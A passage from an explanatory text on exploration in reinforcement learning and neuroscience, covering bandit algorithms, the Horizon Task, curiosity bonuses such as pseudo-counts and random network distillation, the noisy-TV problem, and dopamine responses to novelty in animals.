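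*Thompson sampling* represents the agent's beliefs about each option as a probability distribution. It draws one random value from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. If the agent starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely, its beliefs after these tries are a Beta(13, 9) distribution for A and a much wider Beta(3, 3) for B. B's draw is higher than A's about a third of the time.

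The rules differ more clearly if the agent collects ten times as much data and the averages stay the same:

| Rule | Chance of picking B after 24 tries | Chance of picking B after 240 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Softmax, inverse temperature 5 | 38% | 38% |
| UCB1 | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 34% | 12% |

The extra evidence does not change how often epsilon-greedy and softmax pick B. Thompson sampling picks B less often because it is now fairly certain that A is better. UCB1's bonus for B has shrunk from 1.26 to 0.52, but it is still enough to put B ahead.

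*Random exploration* means making choices more variable, as epsilon-greedy and softmax do. *Directed exploration* means favouring the options about which least is known, as UCB does. Thompson sampling is harder to classify. With two options and bell-shaped beliefs, it picks the first with probability

Φ((Q₁ − Q₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Q is the estimated value of an option, σ is the uncertainty of the estimate and Φ converts the result into a probability. Only the combined uncertainty matters, so more of it pushes the choice towards 50:50 but never makes the worse-looking option the favourite. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this stops being true with more than two options. Suppose two well-known options are worth about 1 (σ = 0.1) and a third, barely known, has an estimated value of 0.9 (σ = 1). Thompson sampling picks the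 third about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%.

### The Horizon Task

In an ordinary bandit experiment, it is hard to tell which kind of exploration people are using. People learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the ones that pay well. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) point out in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* that the least-known option therefore soon tends to be the one that has paid worst. A person who picks it might want information or might be choosing carelessly.

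Wilson, Geana and colleagues avoided this problem with the Horizon Task in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014). In each game, two slot machines give between 1 and 100 points per play, and one has a higher average. The experimenters dictate the first four choices. In some games the participant has to play one machine once and the other three times, and in the rest each machine twice. The participant then gets either one free choice or six. Information gained by exploring is useful only in the long games, because the short ones have no later choice in which to use it.

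The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games, when participants have seen the same amount and only the number of remaining choices differs. If people are more likely in long games to pick the machine they have seen only once, they are directing their exploration. When they have seen both machines twice, neither offers more information, so picking the one with the lower average more often in long games counts as random exploration. The short games also provide a baseline for each person's general liking for the unknown and carelessness.

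The standard model of the task, leaving out any preference for left or right, is

P(less-known machine) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ΔR + bonus)/noise))

where ΔR is how much more the less-known machine has paid on average. Suppose it has paid 4 points less. With no bonus and a noise of 5, a person picks it 31% of the time. Raising the noise to 20 raises this to 45%, and no amount of noise can take it past 50%. A bonus of 6 points with the noise back at 5 takes it to 60%.

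Wilson and colleagues found that both the bonus and the noise were higher in long games. The larger bonus makes sense because information is worth more when there is time to use it. The added noise is more puzzling because, as *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the optimal strategy in this task involves no randomness. People may use noise anyway because it takes little mental effort. Someone who chooses more variably will sometimes try the other machine without working out what the information is worth.

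Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, separated the two kinds of exploration in another way, using the curve that shows how often people choose the left option as its estimated advantage grows. A UCB rule shifts the whole curve in favour of whichever option is more uncertain. Thompson sampling leaves the midpoint where it is but flattens the curve when total uncertainty is high. Gershman found both effects in two experiments, and a hybrid of the two rules fitted the choices best.

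People's choices therefore depend on the same two quantities that these algorithms use: the total uncertainty and the difference in uncertainty between the options. This suggests that people and the algorithms use the same signal, though not necessarily through the same mechanism. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed Gershman's data with an agent that learned its own strategy under a limit on the strategy's complexity. The agent fitted the data much better than the earlier algorithms did. Varying the limit also reproduced much of the variation between people in how they explored.

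### Whether random exploration is really random

The "noise" in these models is whatever they fail to predict. If a diner avoids a favourite restaurant because a former partner is inside, the choice looks random to a researcher who does not know about the partner.

In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested whether seemingly random choices have hidden reasons. They gave 65 students the same Horizon Task games twice, several minutes apart, without telling them that the games repeated. If something on the screen determined the choice, people should choose the same way both times. If the choices came from random noise that was independent each time, they should differ by a predictable amount. For example, someone who picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time should choose differently in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8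 = 32% of the pairs.

The students' consistency fell between the two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimated that what was on the screen determined about 14% of the variability, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%. Up to 86% could be random. The method tends to underestimate the part that depends on the screen, and it counts everything else as random, including effects of earlier games.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for hidden patterns with more flexible models. They pooled Horizon Task data from 1,392 participants, about 1.27 million trials, and trained seven types of neural network to predict the first free choice. The standard model has only three adjustable parameters, so it might treat a complicated strategy as noise. If it does, and people use that strategy more in long games, the networks should improve predictions most in those games.

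The standard model, fitted to each participant separately, predicted 79.9% of choices in short games and 73.7% in long ones. Networks given the participant's identity averaged 81.9% and 75.9%. This was about two points better in both cases, so the gap between short and long games stayed at about six points.

The gap also appeared in each participant's first game, so it did not depend on practice. In that test, the gap was 7.5 points for the networks and 11.3 for the standard model. This is weak evidence that the networks had found hidden structure, because they were less accurate than the standard model in both kinds of game, especially the short ones. Adding information about earlier games did not close the gap either. Within long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained.

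These results make it unlikely that the extra variability is an artefact of an overly simple model, but they don't show that the brain contains a source of randomness. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the networks had no information about where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how alert or bored they were. The networks also could not have predicted a computer's "random" numbers from such data, even though those numbers usually come from a deterministic procedure. Luo and colleagues cite some more direct evidence of neural noise from recordings in monkeys, in which prefrontal activity became more variable during random exploration and carried weaker signals about the coming choice.

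The brain may be able to explore without adding any randomness, by giving less weight to reward so that its ordinary variability has more influence. Wang and Wilson found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion in long games, and a lower weight on reward is a simple explanation. Suppose a person compares w × ΔR + noise with zero, where w is the weight on reward. Dividing by w gives ΔR + noise/w, so halving w has the same effect as doubling all the noise.

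Some of this variability may come from mistakes rather than exploration, because working out the best choice is harder when six choices remain than when one does. That would also explain why people's choices became more predictable towards the end of long games.

### Recurrent networks with more and less capacity

If directed exploration takes more computation than random exploration, agents with more capacity should rely more on directed exploration. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, using recurrent networks of six sizes, from 48 to 576 units. They trained the networks by meta-reinforcement learning, described earlier, on many bandit problems and without intrinsic reward. They then compared 30 networks of each size with 31 people on a four-option bandit whose payouts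 drifted over 300 choices, so a poor option could later become the best.

To measure exploration, they fitted the choices of networks and people with a softmax model that included a bonus for uncertainty. Only the largest networks had a bonus clearly above zero. Larger networks also made fewer random choices. Training on reward alone therefore produced directed exploration only in networks with enough capacity. The bonus averaged 0.80 in the largest networks and 1.48 in people, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. The two groups explored randomly to a similar degree, and neither clearly earned more.

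Even so, people switched options on 29% of choices, compared with 13% for the largest networks, which had a stronger tendency to repeat earlier choices. People who switched more tended to do worse. Flimm and colleagues suggest that people might have been looking for patterns in payouts that had none, or were simply curious, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The networks had practised this kind of problem 50,000 times, though with faster-drifting payouts, while each person completed only one run.

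### Stimulating the frontopolar cortex

Brain imaging had linked exploration to the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, but many of those studies could not separate directed from random exploration. Zajkowski and colleagues combined the Horizon Task with magnetic stimulation. They applied rapid pulses over the right frontopolar cortex for 40 seconds, a treatment that can dampen activity for up to 50 minutes. In a separate session, the same people received the pulses over the top of the head as a control.

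Among the 25 people who completed both sessions, frontopolar stimulation reduced directed exploration, lowering the information bonus in long games by about 4.8 points. Decision noise did not clearly change in either kind of game. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of exploration depend on at least partly different brain systems. But the key statistical result was only modestly convincing (p = 0.036), and with 25 people, a small effect on random exploration could easily go undetected. The pulses may also have affected neighbouring or connected areas.

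The two systems may still share some control. In a larger sample of 277 people, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who did more directed exploration also tended to do more random exploration, although the correlation was weak (0.29). They suggest that a common drive to explore could set the level of both.

Later stimulation studies have used different tasks. In *No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex*, Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko (2025) passed a weak current through the right frontopolar area of 42 people who were learning which button went with which number. The correct combinations changed without warning. The current did not affect how much people explored, but it also produced no detectable change in blood oxygen in the target area, so the current may have been too weak. The experiment did not measure directed exploration separately,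 so it provides little evidence about the earlier result.

Ainsworth, Galeazzi and colleagues stimulated the frontopolar cortex of two macaques directly through electrodes (*Transient frontopolar cortex stimulation induces prolonged disruption to counterfactual processing*, 2025). The monkeys had to match pictures by colour or by shape, and the correct rule switched without warning. Even after learning the current rule, they occasionally tried the other one. They rarely chose a picture that matched neither, which suggests that they were checking the alternative rather than choosing at random. Bursts of activity in the frontopolar cortex tracked the estimated value of the rule they were not using.

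Ainsworth and colleagues then stimulated the frontopolar cortex on a single trial, about ten trials before the rule changed. The monkeys checked the other rule less often and took longer to adapt when it became correct. This is consistent with the area helping to decide when to look at alternatives. However, the study had only two monkeys and did not test whether they preferred the option they knew least about.

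### Imaging and noradrenaline

Imaging studies can show where brain activity changes with uncertainty, but not whether exploration depends on that activity. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020) reports on the two quantities behind Gershman's effects. A region towards the front of the right prefrontal cortex tracked the difference in uncertainty between two options, and another further back tracked their total uncertainty. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable* pools imaging studies and finds that activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex differs between exploring and exploiting. Such studies often count any choice of a lower-valued option as exploration, so some of these differences may reflect giving up reward more than seeking information.

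Researchers can use drugs to intervene on random exploration. Much of this work concerns noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, which some theories link to how variable an animal's choices are. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) tested atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, using the Horizon Task. As the researchers had predicted, the drug affected random but not directed exploration. However, it reduced random exploration, while they had expected an increase.

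*Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021) found that a drug that blocks some noradrenaline receptors reduced epsilon-greedy choices, which ignore what the person has learned about the options. So a drug that raises noradrenaline and one that blocks some of its effects both made choices less random. The tasks and measures differed, and choices might be most variable at some intermediate level of noradrenaline. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noradrenaline simply acts like the temperature in softmax.

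### What bandits leave out

Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, argue that bandits lack a basic feature of real exploration, that an action can be useful because of where it leads. A wildlife photographer may climb down from a tree to reach another part of the forest, even though there is nothing to photograph on the way. In a bandit, every option is always available, so an agent never has to plan several steps ahead to reach something it knows little about, which is a problem for algorithms that rely on information gain.

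People also have prior knowledge that they can seldom use in bandit tasks. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned a video game much faster than a program did. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and enemies, people learned much more slowly, while the program did about as well as before. Most of people's advantage in such a game may come from knowing what is worth trying, which has little to do with how they balance exploring and exploiting.

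Even in bandit tasks, the usual measures of exploration depend on assumptions about how people learn. Researchers typically estimate the value a person assigns to each option and count any choice other than the highest-valued one as exploration. But a person might adjust a policy directly without storing values, as the simulated mice in Coddington and colleagues' work did, and then it is unclear which choices would count. People also tend to see patterns in random sequences, so a choice that looks exploratory may follow from a mistaken theory about the machine. Fox and colleagues cite a bandit study in which most choices of the lower-valued option came from imprecise calculation rather than exploration.

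It is also unclear how much bandit behaviour reveals about a person's curiosity elsewhere. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) reports that exploration could be measured across several common bandit tasks but was not linked to personality or psychiatric assessments. The lack of a link does not prove that the tasks are artificial, because questionnaires are imperfect measures too. More realistic tasks would help, but they make the Horizon Task's controls harder to apply. When people can explore freely, they again learn most about the options they already like.

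## Novelty and surprise as rewards

An agent in a maze, unlike one in a bandit task, has to travel to the places it knows least about, and an intrinsic reward can make the trip worthwhile. Berlyne listed both novelty and surprise as causes of curiosity, and engineers have since written formulas for each.

*Novelty* is how rarely the agent has met a situation before. If N is the number of times it has been in a state, including now, a common bonus is

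r_int = 1/√N

With this bonus, a mouse would earn 1 for its first visit to a dead end, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore falls at about the same rate as the agent's reducible uncertainty about that state. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that most theoretical results on exploration depend on this relationship, including a limit on how far an agent with such a bonus can fall short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N has no such guarantee, because the agent may stop exploring too early.

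*Surprise* is how improbable an observation was, given the state the agent was in and the action it took:

surprise = −ln p(observation | last state and action)

The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent's world model assigned to it. An observation the model treated as certain has a surprise of 0, one with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit.

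Something familiar can be surprising when it turns up in an unexpected place. Suppose a mouse has drunk from the water port 200 times and has also visited a dry dead end 200 times. If it then finds a drop of water at the dead end, neither the water nor the place is novel, but the combination is very surprising. Conversely, when the mouse reaches a junction for the first time, the junction is novel but unsurprising if it has the same T-shape as all the others, as the mouse expected.

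The distinction between novelty and surprise depends on what the designer counts as a state. If a state includes both the place and what is there, then "water at this dead end" has a count of zero and is novel after all. This choice matters a lot once the agent encounters something random.

### A screen with 50 images

Suppose one dead end has a screen that shows one of 50 images at random each time the agent looks. Once the agent has learned that all 50 are equally likely, it can't improve its predictions. Each image has a probability of 1/50, so its surprise stays at ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. The corridor outside soon becomes fully predictable, and its surprise falls to zero. An agent that treats surprise as a reward will therefore end up in front of the screen and stay there, which is the simplest form of the noisy-TV problem.

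A novelty bonus helps, but the agent still looks at the screen too much. After 1,000 looks, it has seen each image about 20 times, so an image earns a bonus of about 0.22, compared with 0.03 for the corridor after 1,000 steps there. Each image has been seen less often than the corridor because the agent in effect treats the screen as 50 different places. The mouse maze has 127 junctions and dead ends. An agent there that always sought out whatever it had seen least would spend about 28% of its time at the screen, since 50 of the 176 things it could see would be there. But it would still explore the rest of the maze, and the bonus for the images would keep shrinking.

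The novelty bonus also fails if the images never repeat. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) simulates such a world as a grid of 900 cells. In half of them, the agent sees a pattern of 200 random on-off pixels that is redrawn at every visit. There are so many possible patterns that each one is almost certainly new.

| After 1,000 observations | Surprise | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0.03 |
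| Screen with 50 images | 3.9 nats | 0.22 |
| Screen with 200 random pixels | 139 nats | 1 |

An agent that counted its visits to each cell and ignored the pixels would not have this problem. But its designer would have to know in advance that only the location matters.

### Counting frames that never repeat

Video games pose a similar difficulty even without a noisy screen. Two frames are rarely identical, so a program that counts exact frames treats almost every frame as new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate, the *pseudo-count*. They calculated it from a density model, which assigns a probability to each frame based on the frames the agent has seen so far.

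Let ρ be the probability of a frame before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability the model gives to the same frame immediately afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ earlier sightings in n̂ frames, these would be

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a model assigns a frame a probability of 1%. If training on the frame once more raises this to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If it raises the probability only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10. A small change means the model had already learned a lot from that frame or similar ones.

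Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings, though it was much smaller. Unlike an exact count, it also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting at the start, because pseudo-counts generalise between similar scenes.

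They then added a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to the score in several games where random exploration works badly. The most famous of these is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get past traps in a series of underground rooms and earns points only after long sequences of correct moves. Most published programs averaged close to zero on this game. With the bonus, the agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, and in one run it consistently scored 6,600 points.

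*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extended the method to neural networks. It pointed out that the theory works only if the density model learns more and more slowly. Otherwise, the difference between ρ and ρ′ does not shrink as it should, and a frame may never seem familiar.

### Predicting what the agent's actions do

Surprise is easier to estimate, because a program can train a network to predict the next frame and use the prediction error as a reward. If the predicted distribution is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the squared error equals the surprise, −ln p, apart from constants. But most of a frame may be irrelevant to the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely,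 even though they don't affect it.

Their solution, the *intrinsic curiosity module*, uses two networks. One receives two consecutive frames and works out which action the agent took between them. To do this, it has to turn each frame into a set of features, φ, that capture what the agent's actions change, such as its position. Encoding the leaves would not help. The other network takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of this prediction:

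r_int = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

where η sets the scale. Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, where the only reward was for finding a vest, and in Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. Curiosity proved crucial for finding the vest from distant starting points. In Super Mario Bros., curiosity alone took the agent through a large part of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

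The module should ignore a screen that changes by itself, because the images carry no information about the agent's last action. But if the agent has a remote control and the image changes only when it presses a button, the change reveals the action, so the features have to include the image. The agent still cannot predict which image comes next. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) treats these cases separately, because a method that handles a television that is already on may fail when the agent can switch it on.

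In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the remote-control version in a simulated maze. An agent that controlled a source of randomness could reward itself without making progress.

The same study ran curious agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. Agents using the features from Pathak and colleagues' method outscored a randomly acting program in 75% of the games. Replacing these features with the output of an untrained, random network reduced this only to 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but the agents' behaviour was often sensible. In Breakout, for example, knocking out bricks makes their pattern more complicated, so an agent that seeks surprise also earns points. Dying returns the agent to a start screen it can already predict, so it has a reason to stay alive.

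Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in these games partly because game designers are good at guiding players from one interesting thing to the next. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

### Random network distillation

Later the same year, an overlapping team published *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which uses prediction errors to measure novelty. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each frame into a list of arbitrary numbers, and a second network is trained to predict those numbers on the frames that the agent sees. The second network's error is low on frames similar to those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a novelty bonus.

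This calculation doesn't use the previous state or action, so a familiar event in the wrong place would get only a small bonus if the frame itself looked familiar. The method, usually shortened to RND, handles the 50-image screen about as well as a count does. Each image always produces the same target numbers, so the second network eventually learns all 50 and the bonus fades.

The novelty signal would disappear, even in places the agent had never visited, if the second network learned to copy the first perfectly. To test whether this happens, the researchers trained the second network on handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new examples of that digit was high when the training set contained few examples of it and fell as the number grew, so in practice ordinary training did not generalise well enough to remove the signal.

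The agents also kept separate value estimates for points and for novelty, so that the two could follow different rules when a game ended. Novelty in later games still counted, because otherwise a curious agent might have avoided any risky jump, even one that led to a secret room. Points from later games did not count, since an agent could then have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this endlessly.

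On six hard Atari games, the researchers compared RND with an agent that had no bonus and with one whose bonus was the error in predicting the next frame's features, which is a form of surprise. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Game | RND | Surprise bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
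| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The RND agent was the first to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. It needed nearly two billion frames, or about a year of non-stop play at 60 frames a second.

The surprise-driven agent did worse in that game than the agent with no bonus because it had found its own noisy TV. The test version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so at the boundary between two rooms, the agent could not tell whether its next step would take it across. It moved back and forth between the rooms, which look quite different, and got a large prediction error each time.

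Burda and colleagues concluded that the RND bonus works for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span much of a level. For example, the first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors but only four keys, and the last room is behind two doors. To finish the level, a player has to save keys for those two doors by leaving others closed, even though opening those others earns points immediately. RND agents only occasionally found this solution.

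Later programs have scored higher. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, using RND and another novelty bonus that reset at the start of each game. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, which kept an archive of places it had reached and returned to a promising one before exploring further, so it did not need a fading bonus to lead it there again.

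Researchers have continued to find weaknesses in RND. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make RND's bonus more consistent by drawing the target numbers from a probability distribution instead of fixing them. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy TV in one room of a small simulated world. An RND agent spent about two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a single goal. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but the noise had created many of those states. The TV lowered success rates only modestly, by about 11% for RND and 8% for the other agent. These results fit the calculation for the 50-image screen, in which a novelty-seeking agent spends too long with the images but does not get stuck.

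### Dopamine as a novelty bonus

Dopamine neurons often respond to new things that have never come with a reward, which a simple reward prediction error cannot explain. Kakade and Dayan (2002) proposed an explanation in *Dopamine*: the brain adds a novelty bonus, n, to the reward before it calculates the error:

δ = r + n + V(s′) − V(s)

V is the value of a state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. This puts the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward that curious programs use into the dopamine signal, so the animal can learn a route to something novel as it would learn a route to food.

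The drawback is that the animal may keep pursuing novelty at the expense of food. Kakade and Dayan therefore considered a second type of bonus, which engineers call a shaping bonus. Each state gets a "potential", φ, which is high if the state is novel, and the bonus is the change in potential from one state to the next:

δ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s) + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a new tone has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0. The bonus is +1 when the tone starts and −1 when the animal moves on to the next state. The two cancel out, so the tone attracts attention without changing which policy earns the most reward. But the bonus may change which policy is best if the potential shrinks as the tone becomes familiar.

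The two versions predict different dopamine responses. A shaping bonus produces a burst and then a dip from the first trial. An ordinary novelty bonus produces a dip only after some learning, and only if the bonus lasts for more than a moment. Recordings from a cat that heard an initially unfamiliar tone repeatedly showed a burst and a dip, but it was unclear how the dip had developed over the first few trials.

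A burst followed by a dip can also come from an ordinary prediction error. In another experiment, a monkey faced two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. Its dopamine neurons fired briefly even when the empty box opened. Kakade and Dayan suggested that the monkey could not tell at first which box had opened. If the food is worth 2 and both boxes seem equally likely, the expected reward jumps to 1 and then falls to 0 when the monkey recognises the empty box. A brief response to an unrewarded stimulus therefore does not by itself show that the brain has computed novelty.

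Evidence from people is less direct. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* cites brain-imaging studies in which new pictures activated the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons, but such scans do not measure dopamine itself.

### Surprise in the dopamine signal

In *Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*, Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) objected that dopamine neurons also respond to surprise without novelty, as when a familiar light comes on unexpectedly. Animals will also learn an action that only switches on a light, whereas a novelty bonus is supposed to increase exploration in general.

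In their alternative, any unexpected change acts as a temporary reward. An animal that happens to switch on a light repeats what it was doing until it has worked out which movement caused the light. The light is then predictable and stops being rewarding, but the animal has learned a new action that it may later use to get food. Mirolli and colleagues built a simulated robot that had to learn several actions before it could earn a lasting reward. When the task was complex enough, the robot did well only if it received both kinds of reward.

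This account has the same weakness as a surprise bonus in a program. If the animal's movement switched on a screen with 50 random images, the result would never become predictable and the reward would never fade. Real animals may not always prefer more surprise. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) found that monkeys playing a touchscreen game without rewards tended to choose moderate unpredictability.

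Dopamine can respond to unexpected events even when the animal is learning about pain. In *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect a foot shock after a tone, then left out the shock on a fifth of the trials. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, rose when the shock didn't come and stayed high for longer than after a real shock.

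The researchers call the missing shock novel, although it is closer to surprise as defined here. The dopamine response to it might also be a plain reward prediction error, since no shock is better than a shock. But dopamine rose after real shocks as well, which is hard to explain if it only signals that things are going better than expected. Adding an unfamiliar light to the tone also increased dopamine, and relief cannot explain that increase because the shock still came as usual.

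### From novelty to uncertainty

A novelty signal would be more useful for exploration if the brain could turn it into a measure of how much it has left to learn about each option. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* presents a model of how this might happen, using two pathways through the striatum that have opposite effects on action. Better-than-expected outcomes mainly strengthen the "go" pathway, and worse-than-expected outcomes mainly strengthen the "no-go" pathway. Half the difference between their strengths gives the average reward, Q. Half the sum gives the spread of the rewards, S, because an unpredictable option often strengthens both pathways.

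Dopamine makes the "go" pathway more active and the "no-go" pathway less active. In the model, this gives each option a score of

Q + λ × D × S

where D is the dopamine level and λ is a constant. If D is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the animal has tried the option, the bonus is proportional to S/√n. This is the standard error of the average, so the animal would be using an upper confidence bound rule. For example, if two options both have a spread of 6 and the animal has tried one 4 times and the other 36 times, their standard errors are 3 and 1. The less familiar option gets three times the bonus.

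To see whether dopamine falls in this way, the researchers analysed existing recordings of 58 dopamine neurons in monkeys that were seeing new pictures. Each picture predicted juice with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, the neurons' response did not depend on the chance of juice, but it weakened each time the monkey saw the picture. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the response depended on the chance of juice, as a reward prediction error should.

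The early response fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.79, where n is the number of viewings. By the sixteenth viewing, the part that fades would be at 11% of its original size, compared with 25% under the ideal 1/√n rule. The curve lies between 1/√n and the 1/n rule, which can make an agent stop exploring too soon. The response also became less variable as it weakened. In the model, this variability makes choices more random when options are new, so a single signal can produce both the directed and the random exploration that Gershman found in people. When the dopamine part was based on the monkey recordings, the model fitted Gershman's data about as well as the idealised version.

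This is fairly good evidence that some dopamine neurons carry a signal similar to a count-based bonus. It does not show that monkeys explore because of the signal, since the pictures in the main experiment predicted juice whatever the monkeys did. The response also levelled off above zero, which in the model leaves the animal with a permanent preference for options with variable rewards, even when it has nothing more to learn about them.

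### Seeking novelty without a reward signal

Takaya Ogasawara, Ilya Monosov and colleagues looked for the neurons that make monkeys seek out new objects, and found them outside the usual reward circuit. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), the monkeys could look at objects they had never seen before, but doing so earned them no extra reward. Neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, became active when a new object was about to appear. Weak electrical stimulation there made it easier for the monkeys to shift their gaze, and inactivating the region made them seek novelty less. Predictions of novelty seemed to come largely from a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising and remembering objects.

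Many dopamine neurons, and neurons in a region that helps control them, did not regulate this behaviour. In a news report from the Washington University School of Medicine, Monosov concluded that the mechanism for seeking novelty can be separate from the reward system. If so, Kakade and Dayan's equation cannot fully explain why animals look for new things, because a monkey can do so with little contribution from the dopamine signal that is supposed to carry the bonus.

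Dopamine neurons may respond to novelty mainly when it might lead to a reward, as the pictures in the juice experiment did. This would help reconcile the findings, but it would not explain the response to the cat's tone. Different dopamine neurons may also respond to different kinds of novelty.

Inactivating the zona incerta showed that it contributes to novelty seeking, probably as part of a larger circuit. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes one running from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the midbrain. Increasing activity along this route led animals to investigate more intensively, without changing milder forms of investigation.

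### Novelty as a threat

Animals also avoid new things. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022) describes mammals as seeking or avoiding unfamiliar objects depending on the context. A mouse often does both within a few seconds, stretching towards a new object to inspect it and then backing away.

In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region at its rear that responds to threats and other striking events. They let mice get used to an empty arena for two days, then put an object in it. Dopamine rose as a mouse approached the object, peaked as it began to retreat, and then fell.

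Hungry mice approached the object about as often as well-fed ones but spent more time with it. They also let their tails face it more often, which researchers take as a sign of less wariness. The dopamine response was about the same size in both groups at first, but in the hungry mice it faded faster over repeated visits.

To find out whether dopamine affected the behaviour, Kamath and colleagues used light to activate the relevant neurons whenever a hungry mouse came close to the object. The extra dopamine was similar to the dopamine response in well-fed mice when they first retreated. The stimulated mice spent less time with the object than other hungry mice, but ate just as much in a later test. Dopamine here discouraged exploration, probably without reducing appetite.

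The researchers then manipulated neurons in the hypothalamus that become active during fasting. Activating them in well-fed mice weakened the dopamine response and increased exploration. Suppressing them in hungry mice had the opposite effects, without changing how much the mice ate.

The signal may not stand for threat alone, because dopamine in the same region also rose when mice found and ate an unexpected piece of chocolate. Still, a novelty bonus with a single positive weight does not fit these results well. A larger weight in hungry mice could explain why they stayed longer, but not why mice approach an object and then back away, or why extra dopamine made them leave sooner. A simple alternative would subtract a threat term that fades with experience:

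r_int = attraction − threat

Suppose, for illustration, that attraction is 1/√N after N visits, and that threat is 2/N in a well-fed mouse and 2/N^1.5 in a hungry one. Threat then starts at the same level in both mice but fades faster in the hungry one. The mouse backs away when attraction minus threat is negative and lingers when it is positive.

| Visit | Well-fed mouse | Hungry mouse |
|---|---|---|
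| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| 9 | +0.11 | +0.26 |

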